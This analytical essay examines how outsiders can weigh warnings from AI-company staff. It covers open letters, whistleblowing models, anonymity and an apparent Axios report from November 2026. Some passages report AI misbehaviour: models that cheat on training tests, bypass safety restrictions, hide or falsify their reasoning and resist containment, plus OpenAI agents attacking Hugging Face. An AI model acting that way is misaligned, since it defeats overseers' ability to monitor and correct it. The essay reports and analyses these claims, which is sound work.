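In the model with one insider, seeing that person speak out at a cost of 3 multiplied the observer's odds of danger by 118. That figure assumes the observer picked the person before knowing whether they would speak. In practice, the public hears from whoever comes forward, and a large company has many people who might.

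At that cost, each insider at a safe company has a 0.135% chance of speaking out. If the company has 1,000 staff who decide independently, the probability that at least one of them speaks is:

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

Even if an unsafe company were certain to produce a critic, the likelihood ratio for hearing from at least one would be at most 100% divided by 74%, or about 1.35. An observer who started with a 20% probability of danger would move to about 25%. The existence of a lone dissenter is therefore very weak evidence, although what the dissenter reports may be strong evidence if someone can check it.

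Group size makes a large difference. In an evaluation team of 50, the probability of at least one critic is only 6.5% if the company is safe, so a single critic could multiply the odds that it is unsafe by as much as 15. It therefore helps to know how many people had jobs like the critic's, as well as how many worked for the company.

A long list of names can also contain far less information than its length suggests. Colleagues read the same reports, eat lunch together and persuade one another, so they may all be wrong for the same reason. Correlation measures how closely their errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If n opinions are equally reliable and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

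n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For 1,000 opinions with a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 100.9, so they are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. This follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average typically is from the truth. The variance keeps shrinking as more independent opinions are added, but correlated opinions can't reduce it below the level set by the error they share.

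If the correlation between opinions is 0.1, 100 opinions are worth about 9 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth slightly less than 10. At a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 opinions are worth about 91. Nobody can measure this correlation for the signatories of a letter, but readers can look for its causes, such as a single team, a shared circle of friends or one alarming news story. Ten evaluators who each ran their own test and got the same bad result deserve more weight than 100 people who heard about one test.

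The formula also assumes that the opinions come from a fair sample. People who sign a letter are a selected group, so refusals to sign are also evidence.

### Four letters with very different turnouts

The table compares the best-known letters from AI developers' staff.

| Letter | Request | Signatories | Share of those eligible | Cost of signing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and bring back Sam Altman | More than 700 in the end | About 95% of roughly 770 | Low once most colleagues had signed | Altman returned within days, with a new board |
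| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Developers should let staff criticise them and report risks | 13, of whom 6 were anonymous | Tiny; most signatories were former staff | Potentially high, above all for current staff | OpenAI had a hotline and a new safety committee |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should keep refusing two military uses of AI | 666 on 28 February, and later nearly 1,000 | About 0.3% of Google | Moderate; staff could sign anonymously | Google made a Pentagon deal within months |
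| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools to control the pace of AI development | 1,134 at launch and 1,324 by 2 August | About 4% of three companies, on a rough count | Low at OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 had by far the highest turnout, but outsiders could learn very little about safety from it. The dispute was over what Altman had told the board. Most employees had no access to those conversations, but they knew what he was like to work for, so their signatures were good evidence that they wanted him back.

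Even that evidence was weaker than the high turnout suggests. Microsoft had jobs for everyone, and a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt while the crisis lasted. Once most colleagues had signed, an employee who refused could expect to stand out if Altman returned. The most surprising signatory was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to remove Altman and now asked for his return. His change of mind was better evidence about the board's position than many more engineers' signatures would have been.

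*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. That is too few to show how common their worries were, because the leading developers have so many staff that 13 critics would hardly be surprising even if nothing were wrong.

The letter was informative for another reason. The signatories stated that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves, which is a claim that a lawyer with the contracts could check. They also made four specific requests:

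- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through a critic's vested benefits;
- a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly while protecting trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

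The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously, while six of the eight former employees gave their names. This fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation. The only current employee who gave his name, Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind, but five people are too few to compare how the two companies treat critics. Three eminent researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Their support may have persuaded people to read it, but as outsiders they could not confirm what the contracts contained.

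The Decoder noted that OpenAI had set up an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, the chief executive. These steps would meet only part of the second request. The signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company, and staff might reasonably doubt that a committee with Altman on it would be independent of him.

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In it, Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to keep refusing permission for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The word "keep" implied that the companies had not yet given way, so the letter expressed what the signatories wanted and did not accuse either employer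 of a lapse.

The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees shows how little a first-day count means. Lee (2026) counted 176 signatories from Google and 47 from OpenAI on Friday 27 February. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the next day's counts at 573 and 93, about three times as many in total. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. The number probably grew because more people heard about the letter or felt safer once others had signed, rather than because staff learned so much about military AI overnight.

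Lee put Google's workforce at about 187,000, so the 573 signatories were about 0.3% of it. That percentage understates the concern among people who build AI, because most Google employees work on something else. A smaller letter from the same week may be easier to interpret, because everyone who signed it worked on AI. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to adopt the same limits as Anthropic. But Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position, so they had less reason to fear his reaction.

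### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories warned that AI systems which do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. Many headlines presented the letter as a call to slow down AI, but the signatories asked for the means to slow down and did not ask any company to do so yet.

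People with very different views could agree to that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the site that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes both comments, along with a complaint from Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but defended it because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names. Readers can therefore assume only that each signatory supported the mild request, unless that person added a comment.

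*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the day of publication. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The site soon showed 1,171, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 1,324 on 2 August.

Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduced, compared the number of signatures from each company on the evening of 28 July with the number of people LinkedIn listed there. By that measure, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 of about 5,600), as had about 3% of OpenAI's (350 of about 10,500) and about 2% of Google's (199 of about 10,200).

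These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts omit people without a profile and can include some who have left. Google's figure is the least reliable, because the signatories came from all over the company, including its cloud business, while the denominator seems to cover mainly DeepMind. The 199 signatories would be 0.1% of all 187,000 Google employees.

Even accurate figures for the share of each company's staff who signed wouldn't show that Anthropic's employees had seen the most alarming things. The company attracts people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. Its employees may have been more willing to sign or more likely to hear about the letter.

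The signatories' job titles are more informative than the number of signatures. Many signatories, such as Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike, work on making AI safe, so their support is unsurprising. But the list also includes several people who work on pretraining at OpenAI and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They build the systems that are speeding up AI research, and a slowdown could interrupt their work. Recruiters and sales staff signed too. Their opinions count as much as anyone's in a poll of employees, but they are unlikely to have inside knowledge of automated research.

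People who sign the same letter can have very different degrees of conviction. Jacob Coxon, Robert O'Callahan, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori all signed in July and had all resigned by the end of October. Jasmine Wang also signed, before OpenAI dismissed her. Nobody could have told from the list who would leave, since their names appear among those of hundreds of people who stayed.

The signatories' errors are probably correlated as well. One week before publication, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the incident appeared to have alarmed many people inside and outside the companies. If many signatories signed because of that disclosure, outsiders who had read it already had much of the same evidence.

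### What a letter approved by the employer can reveal

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it. CNN reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

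Employees risk little by signing a letter that their chief executive supports, and some may have hoped to please their managers. The 350 signatures from OpenAI are therefore not evidence of a revolt. Ordinary engineers at Meta may have taken a slightly greater risk because they had no public endorsement behind them, though the company's chief scientist had also signed.

Because OpenAI helped draft the letter, readers can also infer less from what it omits. The signatories did not ask OpenAI to stop training a particular model or to publish its internal test results. Some of them might have liked to, but OpenAI would probably not have endorsed a letter with that request. What employees wrote for themselves is better evidence of what they wanted beyond the agreed text.

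About 70 people had added comments by the end of the first day, and some of the comments are more informative than the letter. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His job required him to follow that progress closely, so his surprise is better evidence than a salesperson's. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Zvi quoted, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find. He gave no figures, but he works on such improvements and was speaking against his professional interest.

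The executives' signatures are a useful record that they endorsed two claims: competition discourages every company from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. If one of them later assures a regulator that the company would stop by itself whenever safety required it, the regulator can ask what has changed. If OpenAI opposed a specific scheme for pacing development, it would have to explain how that fits with its endorsement.

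Agreement between rivals is more impressive than agreement within one firm, and Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that it was a warning people ought to heed. But the companies had a common interest in this request. Each would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down. Supporting the work also required little of them, because the government was to lead it and nobody had to pause in the meantime. Their agreement is good evidence that executives take the risk of a runaway race seriously, but much weaker evidence about how near such a race is.

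The anonymous signatures are harder to explain. On the first day, 267 people, or 24% of the total, hid their names even though two of the largest employers supported the letter. Some may have signed before they knew that. Others may have feared online abuse or a future employer's reaction. Comparing the anonymous share at each company would help, because a much higher share at Google and Meta would suggest that the employer's attitude mattered.

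Neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is among the 20 names at the top of the site, and they may not have signed at all. But Altman had just said publicly that the world might have to pace AI development, and Hassabis had called for an international standards body, so their absence is poor evidence that they disagreed. Zvi noticed that xAI was the one major developer conspicuously missing. That could reflect disagreement, fear or a lack of contact with the organisers, and readers can't tell which from the list alone.

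### Staff protests over military contracts

Google employees had used the same methods eight years earlier. In April 2018 more than 3,100 of them, about 4% of the workforce, asked the chief executive to cancel Project Maven and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen reportedly resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. The protest showed managers that they could lose staff over the project, but it was weaker evidence about the project itself, because most of the signatories had not worked on it and the press had already reported its existence.

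We can't tell from a protest's outcome whether it revealed private information. Google's reversal in 2018 shows that managers thought the contract was not worth the trouble, but not that the signatories were right about the dangers.

In April 2026 Google staff objected again, this time to classified work for the Pentagon. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind, had asked the chief executive to refuse all such work. Google made a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Alex Turner resigned over it in June.

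The share of Google's workforce that signed fell from about 4% in 2018 to about 0.3% for the second letter. Perhaps employees had come to accept military work, had less hope of changing the decision, or were more afraid for their jobs. The second letter, unlike the first, was also about work that had not started. The fall is therefore too ambiguous to measure how worried Google's staff are. The senior names make it less likely that the letter came only from people on the fringes of the company.

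In 2026, the signatories warned that harmful uses of classified systems could occur without employees' knowledge. If so, an absence of complaints about those systems will give outsiders almost no reassurance, because few of the people who might complain will be able to see what happens.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that technology workers who supported Anthropic's stand in February demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon be open with their own staff about contracts with immigration and border agencies. The demand suggests that many of these workers did not know what the contracts contained, so their protest should count as a request for information, not as testimony about them.

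Street protests by outsiders need a separate category. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. A hunger strike is a far greater sacrifice than signing a letter and is convincing evidence of sincerity. But Reichstadter had never seen Anthropic's unpublished tests, so his protest was about equally likely whether or not any particular hidden fact about the company was true (a likelihood ratio of about 1). His arguments may be correct, and readers can judge them as they would a published essay.

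Whether a protest counts as staff dissent depends on the protester's access to the company, not on where the protest takes place. If a company evaluator had joined him on the pavement, that would have been staff dissent. An outsider may also reveal new facts by displaying a leaked document, but then the document is the evidence, and the protester's willingness to suffer adds nothing to it.

### When silence is evidence

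Inaction can also be informative. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, Lohmann (1995) modeled people who could support the status quo, oppose it or abstain, and a policymaker who learned from the abstentions as well as the actions. Silence from an AI developer's staff is reassuring if they would have known about a problem, cared about it, and had an easy and trusted way to report it.

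Suppose a developer's ten evaluators could all sign an anonymous statement that managers had skipped a required test, and someone they trust would check that the signatures were genuine. Each evaluator has a 60% chance of signing if managers did skip the test and a 2% chance if they didn't, to allow for misunderstandings. If the ten decide independently, the probability that nobody signs is about 0.01% if the test was skipped and 82% if it wasn't. So if nobody signs, the odds that managers skipped the test fall by a factor of almost 8,000.

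That figure is far too high for any real company, because the evaluators may share a reason to keep quiet. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something, such as a warning from the company's lawyers, silences all ten whether or not managers skipped the test. The probability of no signatures is then 30% if managers skipped the test and 87% if they didn't, so silence divides the odds that they skipped it by only about 3. With 100 evaluators, silence would divide those odds by only about 1.3. In so large a group, somebody would usually sign by mistake even if managers had not skipped the test, so complete silence would probably mean that something had silenced everyone.

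Fear is one reason employees may share for not signing, and money is another, as with the exit agreements that put former OpenAI employees' shares at risk. Poor coordination can also keep people from signing, even at a company that never punishes anyone. Each of 200 worried engineers might be willing to sign if 50 others did, but if none of them knows about the rest, nobody goes first. Conditional signing is one way around this. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, wrote that he had signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly to establish common knowledge, which means that people know a view is widespread and also know that others know it. The sudden growth of "We Will Not Be Divided" may have come from people who had been waiting for others to sign, though news of the letter was also spreading at the time.

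An observer can sometimes tell why former employees have stayed silent by watching what happens when one possible cause is removed. If they start to criticise a company soon after it releases them from a contract, the contract was probably part of the reason for their silence. If they stay quiet for a year despite journalists' questions, it becomes more likely that they have nothing serious to report, or that something else, such as a duty of confidentiality, still holds them back.

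OpenAI and Anthropic supported "Pacing the Frontier", but on Trask's figures, about 97% of OpenAI's staff and 90% of Anthropic's hadn't signed it by the evening it appeared. Fear of their employer can hardly explain most of the missing signatures. Some staff had probably not seen the letter, and others may have been busy, disliked its appeal to the US government, or thought it too weak. Not signing therefore doesn't show that someone was satisfied with the pace of development.

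Silence is stronger evidence when someone has asked a precise question of the people who would know the answer. A board member learns almost nothing if thousands of employees never mention a particular safety test, because most of them have never heard of it. But if the three people who ran the test decline to confirm that it was complete, and their contracts don't prevent them from answering, the board member has good reason to ask for the records.

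## How the audience changes what a warning reveals

An employee who tells a board member about a failed safety test may describe it differently on X, where colleagues, journalists and shareholders will read the post. To judge a warning, an observer needs to know who the speaker expected to hear it and what the speaker hoped or feared those people would do.

### One message, several listeners

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Farrell and Gibbons asked when listeners have more reason to believe a public statement than a private one. In their model, the statement is cheap talk, and only the speaker knows which of two situations is real. Each of the two listeners acts on what she believes, and the speaker cares about both actions.

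The table applies this to two invented employees of an AI developer, Anna and Ben, who know whether a new model passed a serious safety test. Each number is what the employee gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, so a negative number means the employee would rather deceive that audience. The same reasoning also works with three audiences instead of two.

| Employee | Test result | Regulator | Colleagues | Investors | All three, in public |
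|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Failed | +3 | +1 | −1 | +3 |
| Anna | Passed | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | Failed | +2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Ben | Passed | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |

Anna wants the regulator to inspect the company whatever the test found. In private, she would report a failure even after a pass, so the regulator learns nothing from her. In public, a false alarm would also damage her colleagues' trust in her and lower the value of her shares. She would gain 1 by misleading the regulator and lose 3 by misleading the rest of her audience, so she tells the truth and the regulator can believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline.

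Ben would tell the regulator the truth in private. But he owns a lot of shares and his team resents critics, so if the model failed, he would gain 2 and lose 3 by admitting it publicly. He would announce that the model had passed whether or not it had, so the regulator can learn nothing from his public reassurance. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and a regulator who suspects it should talk to Ben in private.

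Opposite incentives to lie can also cancel out when a speaker addresses two audiences at once. A company wants bond-rating agencies to think it is doing well, and its trade union to think it can't afford higher wages. Neither audience can trust what the company tells it in private, but both may be able to trust what it tells them together.

In the two-situation model, a speaker who has reason to be honest with each listener separately also has reason to be honest with both at once. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker and found cases in which speakers can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. In the laboratory, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second audience changed what speakers communicated to the first.

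A speaker with two audiences may prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons imagined a boss who will promote one of two employees and wants to keep both. If each will stay as long as she has a fair chance, the boss does best by not saying who will get the job. A developer could have a similar reason not to say whether it will release a troubling model. While the decision seems open, researchers who hope the model will be withheld may stay, and investors hoping for a release may keep their shares.

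### What each audience can check and do

| Audience | What it can check | What it can do | Likely effect on the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues and recruits | Colleagues can check many details, recruits very few | Support or shun the speaker, leave, or turn down a job | Discourages exaggeration, but also criticism of the team's own work |
| Board | Internal documents and staff, if it asks for them | Replace managers or delay a release | Rewards precise claims, but deters people who think the board will side with managers |
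| Regulators and legislators | Documents and sworn testimony, where the law allows | Investigate, restrict a model or pass laws | Attracts people who want a change of policy |
| Journalists | Identities, documents and other sources | Publish, protect a name and press the company for a reply | Lets frightened people speak, but favours striking claims |
| Investors | Company filings, but rarely test results | Sell shares, question directors or sue | Makes employees who own shares more cautious |
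| The public | Almost nothing at first hand | Vote, protest or stop using a product | Encourages short, vivid statements with little technical detail |

An employee who writes to the board has good reason to include dates and file names, because a director can look them up. The same details in a post on X would expose the employee to a claim for breach of confidence, and few readers could use them. Jacob Coxon's post therefore lacks evidence partly because of where he published it. An observer who wants facts should ask whether the speaker has also told someone who can check them.

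Legislators can obtain facts that a post leaves out. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon's warning and his colleagues' replies alarmed Congress within days. In the same week, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the attack, which gave the senators specific questions to ask. A statement that AI may kill everyone gives senators a reason to want a law, but it doesn't point them to a particular document they could request.

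Governments can also restrict a model quickly. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions three weeks later. An employee who expects officials to respond this quickly has reason to report a serious flaw, but also has reason to keep quiet about a modest one if they think officials would overreact.

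Investors affect what the company says in reply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and it said in response that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim could reassure customers, officials and shareholders, but it is too general for any of them to test. Statements in a share prospectus deserve more weight, because investors can sue over false ones.

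### Colleagues can make a true report look false

Colleagues are the audience most able to confirm a warning, but they may have reasons not to. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, a member of staff reports a danger to patients. Each colleague privately judges how serious it is, then supports the report, stays silent or helps to build a case against the person who made it. Managers see how many colleagues support the report before they decide whether to act. They take support as a sign that the report is genuine, so a true report with few supporters looks false to them.

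Colleagues who openly support a report take a risk that silent colleagues avoid. A nurse who confirms that something went wrong on a ward has to explain what she was doing there at the time. If many people share responsibility for the problem, many have this reason to keep quiet even though they believe the report. Managers who would rather not investigate can then avoid it without asking anyone to stay silent.

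Suppose that supporting a successful report is worth as much to a colleague as the severity of the problem, minus 1 for the trouble and 2 for the scrutiny. Supporting a report that managers dismiss leaves the colleague 3 worse off than silence. In Ercole's model, a colleague who is only just willing to support the report has no idea how many others will, and treats every level of support as equally likely. If managers act only when half the colleagues support the report, it has a 50% chance of success, and the colleague supports it when:

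0.5 × (severity − 3) ≥ 0.5 × 3

The severity must therefore be at least 6. If managers require support from three-quarters of the colleagues, the chance of success falls to 25% and the threshold doubles to 12. Without the scrutiny, the two thresholds would be 4 and 10.

In this part of the model, colleagues decide simultaneously. If they could watch one another, each person who backed away would make the next one expect the report to fail, so early defections would do more damage. Some colleagues may also file complaints about the whistleblower, which managers can't easily distinguish from honest ones. Ercole cites an independent review at University Hospitals Birmingham that described a climate of fear. Colleagues as well as managers there labelled people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak.

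In the model, protecting whistleblowers from dismissal does not solve this problem, because it doesn't change what supporters risk. More people would make reports, but managers would not accept more of them. The official record can then mislead newcomers, because a file marked "unsubstantiated" may mean that someone investigated and found nothing, or that nobody investigated.

For example, suppose a new manager believes that the organisation investigates 80% of reports, and that 90% of reports are genuine in a healthy organisation but only 40% in an unhealthy one. The manager would then expect 28% of reports to be marked "unsubstantiated" in the healthy organisation (100% minus 80% of 90%) and 68% in the unhealthy one. If the manager starts at even odds, one file marked this way lowers the probability that staff reports are mostly genuine to 29%, and two lower it to about 15%. If nobody had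 investigated, the files would contain no evidence about the staff, but the manager would still have come to distrust them. A new board member at an AI developer could make the same mistake.

Ercole's paper is theoretical and has no data to test these effects. AI researchers can also usually find another job more easily than a nurse who has fallen out with a hospital. But the paper helps explain why Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks could support Coxon so readily. Coxon had made a claim about what people at Anthropic believe, and confirming it did not implicate either of them. If he had said that a particular team had falsified a test, its members would have had to explain their own part in it, so their silence would have been poor evidence that he was wrong.

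### Why companies care what their staff think

Wiblin thinks companies respond to criticism because they fear losing staff and recruits. He says such pressure has a remarkable record given how little effort has gone into it, and he credits this partly to the many people at the companies who want to do the right thing. He expects the pressure to matter more as AI advances faster than governments can legislate.

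One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to halt the training of a dangerous model, only one court in Washington could grant it, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the states' AI legislation. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Dario Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law. Wiblin thought the promised changes would not fix the main problem, and he urged Anthropic's employees to object.

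That episode shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but not that it feared losing staff, because journalists, campaigners and legislators could also read the leaked draft. Staff pressure often fails, as it did when Google went ahead with its Pentagon deal in 2026 despite its employees' petition. The threat of losing staff should be strongest at a company whose recruits care about its reputation for safety. Anthropic has more to lose here than most companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how it has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

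If Wiblin is right, many dissenters will write mainly for their colleagues, even when they publish on X. Colleagues would notice a false claim about a project they know, so the dissenter has reason to be accurate about such details. Colleagues are less able to correct a claim about another team or a prediction about 2030.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published the claim that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

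The sources traced the problem to two features of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing them by cheating, which can include bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch misbehaviour by reading models' written reasoning, but newer models write less of it, and the sources said the most advanced ones sometimes hide or falsify it.

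People at the companies debated fixing the problems, ending the training of new models, or keeping future models for internal use. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one proposal was to give customers access only through products for business, science and mathematics, though researchers warned that internal use was risky too.

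An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies are compatible with most of what the sources said. In the statements Axios printed, neither company denied that models had hidden their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article contained no response from executives to the charge that they would put profits first.

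Lawmakers reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quoted Senator Mark Kelly, who called for independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the following year, given that the alarm was "nearly universal". His claim went further than the article, in which some insiders thought the problems could be solved.

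The lawmakers' statements are evidence of the article's political effect but not of its accuracy, because none of them cited another source for its claims. The same is true of the many news sites that repeated the story. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. His reaction was the most useful to an outside observer, because members of Congress could ask named witnesses which model they had tested and what it did. Ten days later, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicted that Democrats would have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they retook Congress in 2027, but would struggle to overcome President Trump's preference for self-policing.

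Readers still could not establish several things:

- how many of the sources were current employees, and how many worked at each company;
- how many had run the tests or seen the results themselves;
- which models they meant, and whether "impossible to control" described an escape, a failed restriction or a researcher's judgement;
- how many of their colleagues disagreed.

The claim about "many employees" is the hardest to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 staff in total, according to rough LinkedIn counts from July, and the 24 sources are equal to 0.15% of that. They may have described their colleagues' opinions accurately, but their number doesn't prove it. The claim about hidden reasoning has better support, because OpenAI's chief scientist had already said publicly that models were becoming harder to monitor.

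### What anonymity does to a warning

Anonymity reduces the risk of speaking out, so people who would be ruined by a public statement can still give evidence. But some risk remains, and anyone at OpenAI who talked to Axios after the October dismissals knew that the company looked for leakers.

Anonymity also removes both effects that Farrell and Gibbons describe. Ben can now report the failed test without angering his team, but Anna can raise a false alarm without losing her colleagues' trust. An unnamed source faces no personal consequences for exaggerating unless the journalist finds out. The journalist therefore has to do the checking that colleagues would have done, by confirming the source's job, asking for documents, and making sure two sources are not repeating the same rumour.

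When staff take a warning to a journalist, readers have to trust the journalist's reporting, and they rarely learn how the journalist found the sources. Suppose a reporter contacts 250 people at a careful company where 10% of staff are badly worried. If the worried ones agree to talk and the others decline, the reporter will have 25 alarmed sources. Readers could allow for this if the article said how many people the reporter had approached and what the others thought. However, a false story would damage the reputation of a journalist who expects to cover the same companies for years.

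Press accounts of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, show that a few unnamed sources can be more useful than two dozen if their claim is precise. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. The tests took about a week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The Wall Street Journal later put the time for testing at nine days.

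OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team, whom the company made available to the Post, accepted that the schedule had been tight but said the team had completed the work. Both sides therefore agreed that OpenAI had tested the model quickly, but disagreed about whether the testing had been good enough.

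In August 2024 OpenAI published a safety report that rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, a level at which its policy allowed a release. The rating is better evidence about whether the model was too dangerous to release than about whether the process was sound, since a hurried test can still give the right result. The episode is also little evidence of how OpenAI tests its models today. But the unnamed sources had given a length of time, which a reply could confirm or correct, while none of the claims in the Axios report was precise enough for that.

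### Do warnings of danger advertise the product?

Some sceptics think that warnings about dangerous AI are a form of marketing. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" as part of a strategy to have regulation written in the company's favour (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). After the Axios article, a post on Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), dismissed the employees' claims as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

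The idea has some basis. A model that is too dangerous to release must also be very capable, and the Axios article mentioned that an unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. Strict rules can protect large companies, which can afford to comply, from smaller competitors. Employees who own shares would also benefit. The timing looks convenient too, because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, five days before the article, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

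The argument holds even if the people giving the warnings are sincere, because a company could hire sincere people, let them speak, and benefit from the publicity. Albergotti himself judged that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned but said the company still benefited from presenting safety as a problem.

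A warning that a model can't be released is a strange way to sell it, because the warning can lower the model's value to investors. Suppose investors think the next model will earn $100 billion if the company releases it, and they put the chance of release at 90%. They would value it at $90 billion. A warning then persuades them that the model would earn 20% more, or $120 billion, but lowers their estimate of the chance of release to 60%. The value falls to $72 billion. The warning would raise the value only if investors still thought the chance of release was above 75%.

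Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter. The shares fell by as much as 13% on the day of the article, but Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. The fall had begun days earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* linked the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres, and did not mention the employees. At most, the price shows no sign that the warnings made investors more enthusiastic.

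The timing also fits the marketing explanation less well than it first appears. Someone who wanted to raise Anthropic's share price would have planted the story before the sale. Anthropic's rules let some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, so bad publicity that week could have cost them money. OpenAI's employees might still have hoped to gain later, because its shares were not yet publicly traded.

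Anthropic's marketing has relied more on safety than on danger. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while abandoning earlier commitments. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI, a competitor, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. If they are right that Anthropic uses its reputation this way, employees who say it can't control its models are hurting its business.

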